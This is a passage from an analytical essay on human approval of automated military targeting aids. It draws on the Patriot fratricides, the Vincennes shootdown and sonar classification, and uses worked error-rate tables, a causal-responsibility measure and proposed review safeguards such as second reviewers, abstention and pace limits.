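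The Patriot case is the clearest military example of approval failing, but deference was not the only cause. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures that included the displays, software and operating procedures. The operators also had little evidence independent of the system. When Patriot crews identify an aircraft manually, they use its location, speed, radio emissions and response to an electronic identification signal, the same information the automatic mode uses. A careful operator checking this information might catch a badly written rule, but not a transponder that fails to answer.

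The Navy gave people a larger role. An Aegis engagement normally involves several qualified sailors, who can identify tracks themselves even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty, but it also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they had not received the correct response.

In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had struck the USS Stark the year before. Kahn and colleagues treat this as an example of bias against automation. The crew may instead have misread the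 display under stress without deciding to distrust it.

These cases show that human approval can fail to stop a machine's error, and that human control can introduce an error when the machine is right. They do not show which service's approach is safer, because Kahn and colleagues do not compare how many correct decisions each service made, and the two systems defend different things in different places.

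Sonar crews often have more time than air-defence crews but less evidence. Radar measures an aircraft's position and speed, and the aircraft may answer an identification signal. Passive sonar gives a bearing and a sound, and a submarine will not identify itself. A sonar crew may be able to follow a contact for hours, which makes human approval more promising as oversight than it was for Patriot, provided the extra time brings new evidence. Sonar crews are also less likely to learn what they hit. The San Luis crew could hear an explosion after firing a torpedo and still not know whether there had been a submarine.

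The time advantage disappears if the contact is a torpedo. At 40 knots, it covers 6,000 yards in about four and a half minutes and 1,000 yards in about 45 seconds, which is barely enough time to analyse its sound.

### A hundred recommendations

Suppose a reviewer approves 25% of wrong recommendations and refuses 20% of right ones. These rates are illustrative, but they are close to the misuse and disuse rates measured in alert mine hunters. The result depends heavily on how many of the recommendations are wrong.

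| Wrong recommendations, out of 100 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones approved | 2.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Right ones approved | 72 | 40 | 8 |
| Right ones refused | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of approved recommendations that are wrong | 3% | 24% | 74% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones in all three columns. With 10 wrong recommendations, approval looks like effective oversight, although the reviewer also rejects 18 correct ones. With 90 wrong recommendations, nearly three quarters of the attacks the reviewer approves are mistakes. Even a well-built aid could be wrong this often when targets are rare.

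Approval is better than letting the aid act alone in all three cases if a wrong attack is much worse than a missed one. But the crew can also refuse everything. Take the earlier assumption that attacking a trawler is nine times as bad as sparing a submarine, and count each spared submarine as one unit of harm:

| Wrong recommendations, out of 100 | 10 | 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 90 | 810 |
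| Review each one | 40.5 | 204.5 |
| Refuse everything | 90 | 10 |

With 90 wrong recommendations, the reviewer does about twenty times as much harm as a crew that switches the aid off and attacks nothing. At these error rates and weights, review is the best of the three policies only when between about 3% and 26% of recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who knew that most recommendations were wrong should become stricter and would then do better than these figures. Sonar crews seldom learn enough about their contacts to know how many recommendations are wrong.

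### How much of the decision belongs to the human?

A person may have the final say and still have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure this influence with information theory. They call it causal responsibility, to distinguish it from the duties that an organisation formally gives someone. For an aid and an operator who each choose between two answers, the measure is:

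responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's decision and Y is the aid's recommendation. The entropy H(X) measures how unpredictable the decisions are. It is 1 if the operator chooses each of two options equally often and 0 if the decision is always the same. H(X|Y) measures how unpredictable the decisions remain to someone who knows the aid's recommendation.

Responsibility is 0 if the operator always copies the aid, because the advice then fully predicts the decision, and 1 if the operator's decisions are unrelated to the advice. Suppose the aid recommends attacking half of all contacts, and the operator follows 90% of its recommendations to attack and 90% of its recommendations not to. H(X) is then 1 and H(X|Y) is 0.47, so the operator's responsibility is 47%.

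The measure shrinks as the aid improves, even if the operator does everything right, because the operator needs stronger evidence to overrule a better aid and has it less often. The next table applies the measure to an operator with a d' of 1.5, who would be right 77% of the time without the aid. It assumes that half of all contacts are targets, that both kinds of error are equally bad, that the aid's errors are unrelated to the operator's, and that the operator uses the advice as well as possible.

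| Aid alone is right | Operator and aid together are right | Operator follows the aid | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 80% | 75% | 81% |
| 84% | 87% | 92% | 41% |
| 93.3% | 93.8% | 98% | 12% |

With the best aid, the operator improves accuracy by only half a percentage point. The operator adds even less if both tend to misjudge the same contacts, which is likely when they use the same sound. A navy could require human approval in all three cases, but in the last one approval would cause a delay and add very little judgement.

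Douer and Meyer tested their measure in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items using aids of varying quality. Its predictions correlated strongly with how much people actually influenced the result and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was good for the result. Bartlett and McCarley found the same disuse.

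An operator can have a high responsibility score without providing good oversight. For example, an operator who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would score 100%. Operators can also score low without deferring blindly. If the aid and the operator were both nearly perfect and used separate evidence, they would almost always agree, so the operator would score close to zero but still stop most of the aid's rare mistakes. A navy should therefore measure how often the operator corrects the aid as well as how often the operator disagrees with it.

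The measure is most useful as a warning against blaming the operator. If an operator's own information could hardly ever have changed the decision, punishing them for a wrong attack will not make the next one less likely. The people who chose the aid, its threshold and the time allowed for review had more influence on the result.

### Safeguards at the moment of decision

Asking operators to classify a contact before they see the aid's answer should stop the label from influencing what they hear. Mackie's experiment with false suggestions is a good reason to try this method, but it did not test it. The Dalhousie students with two advisers all recorded a first impression before seeing any advice, so there was no comparison group. The display could show the bearing, so that the operator knows which contact to examine, and hide the label. The method might also increase disuse of the aid, because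 people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two kinds of prompt to make operators reconsider. A reflection machine questions the operator's reasoning, and a defeater presents a reason to doubt the aid's conclusion. Experiments suggest that a general reminder to check would do little. The students in Manzey's experiments received such a reminder, and most of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment had opened all the readings needed to check it.

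It seems more promising to prompt the operator with specific contrary evidence, such as a bearing that changes too fast for the aid's assumed range. The prompt must appear more often with wrong advice than with right advice to be informative. The questioning voice in Carter's experiment identified every error, but an aid that could detect all its own errors could correct them.

There is better evidence for letting operators see the aid fail during training. In Manzey's research, an early failure made students much less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. In sonar training, an instructor would have to point out the failure.

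Adding a second reviewer prevents more wrong attacks but also blocks more correct ones. Suppose two reviewers have the rates used above, make unrelated errors, and must both approve. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, the pair approves only 0.6 of the wrong ones, compared with 2.5 for a single reviewer, but refuses 32 of the right ones, compared with 18. If attacking a trawler is nine times as bad as sparing a submarine, the second reviewer reduces total harm only from 40.5 to 38. If 90 of the 100 are wrong, harm falls from 204.5 to 54, which is still worse than refusing everything.

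These gains depend on the reviewers being independent. A second reviewer who hears the first one's opinion, or listens to the same faint recording, may add almost nothing. Ramos had agreement from snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts, and the torpedo reports in the Gulf of Tonkin seemed to confirm one another. One reviewer with different evidence, such as a recent picture of shipping in the area, could help more than several who share the same display.

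An aid can also withhold a recommendation when it is uncertain. Orescanin's network for faults in seabed images concentrated about 80% of its errors in the most uncertain fifth of its answers. If an engagement aid did equally well, it would withhold 20 of the 100 recommendations, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, and the reviewer would then approve 0.5 wrong recommendations. But the crew would have to decide about the 20 withheld contacts without advice, and 12 of them would be real targets. If the crew treated every withheld recommendation as a refusal, the number of lost targets would rise from 18 to nearly 28.

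Abstention is also least dependable when a contact is unlike anything in the training data. Hu's system gave a known label to 42% of sound clips from ship types it wasn't trained on. A navy therefore can't assume that its aid will abstain from recommending an attack on an unfamiliar kind of trawler.

The directive firmly supports retesting after an update because it requires tests of changes to a weapon system. The remaining gap is the operator, whose habits fit the previous version. A navy could use signal injection to give each reviewer a mixture of recommendations known to be right or wrong. If a reviewer refused 11 wrong ones in a row, the navy could be 95% confident that the reviewer approves fewer than 25% of wrong recommendations. If the reviewer also approved 14 right ones in a row, the navy could have the same confidence that the reviewer refuses fewer than 20% of right recommendations.

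The test needs both recommendations that should be refused and recommendations that should be approved, since a reviewer who refused everything would pass the first half. Even a good reviewer who makes each kind of error only 5% of the time has about a 28% chance of getting all 25 right. A navy could not repeat the test for every crew after every five-minute retraining, so if it wants tested reviewers, it will probably have to update engagement aids less often than engineers could.

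Limiting the pace of recommendations protects the time needed to review them. A reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each can examine at most 80 an hour without a break. Suppose an aid produces 120 an hour, 12 of them wrong, and the crew approves any that the reviewer cannot reach. If 8 of the wrong ones are among the 80 examined and the reviewer misses 2 of those, the crew would approve 6 wrong recommendations, including the 4 that were never examined. If the reviewer had time for all 120 and missed the same share, the total would be 3.

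Torpedo attacks on submarines will hardly ever come up this often, but an aid that recommends destroying mines could produce such a queue. The evidence that people use extra time well is limited, because the veto experiment by Lorenz and colleagues is hard to interpret. A pace limit at least prevents recommendations from arriving too fast for anyone to check.

### What it costs to refuse a correct warning

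Nearly all these safeguards make people slower or more likely to refuse, which is harmful when the aid is right. In the first example, the reviewer refuses 18 of 90 correct recommendations. The navy might lose a day if these concerned mines that a vehicle could inspect again the next day, but it could lose ships if they concerned incoming torpedoes.

Delay matters even if the operator eventually agrees with the recommendation. If a crew receives a torpedo warning at 1,000 yards, a 45-second review could end just as the torpedo arrives. The directive makes some allowance for this by exempting certain defensive systems from senior review. They must defend a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, target only equipment, and have an operator supervising them. An automatic weapon against torpedoes could qualify, but it would still need a low false alarm rate,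 because the ship's own rudder can make a sound that resembles a torpedo, as it did on the Maddox.

A crew also need not respond to every recommendation in the same way. Because turning away has few drawbacks, the crew could do it at once and examine the evidence afterwards. They should review separately whether to fire at the submarine that supposedly launched the torpedo, even if the aid presents both actions as one recommendation.
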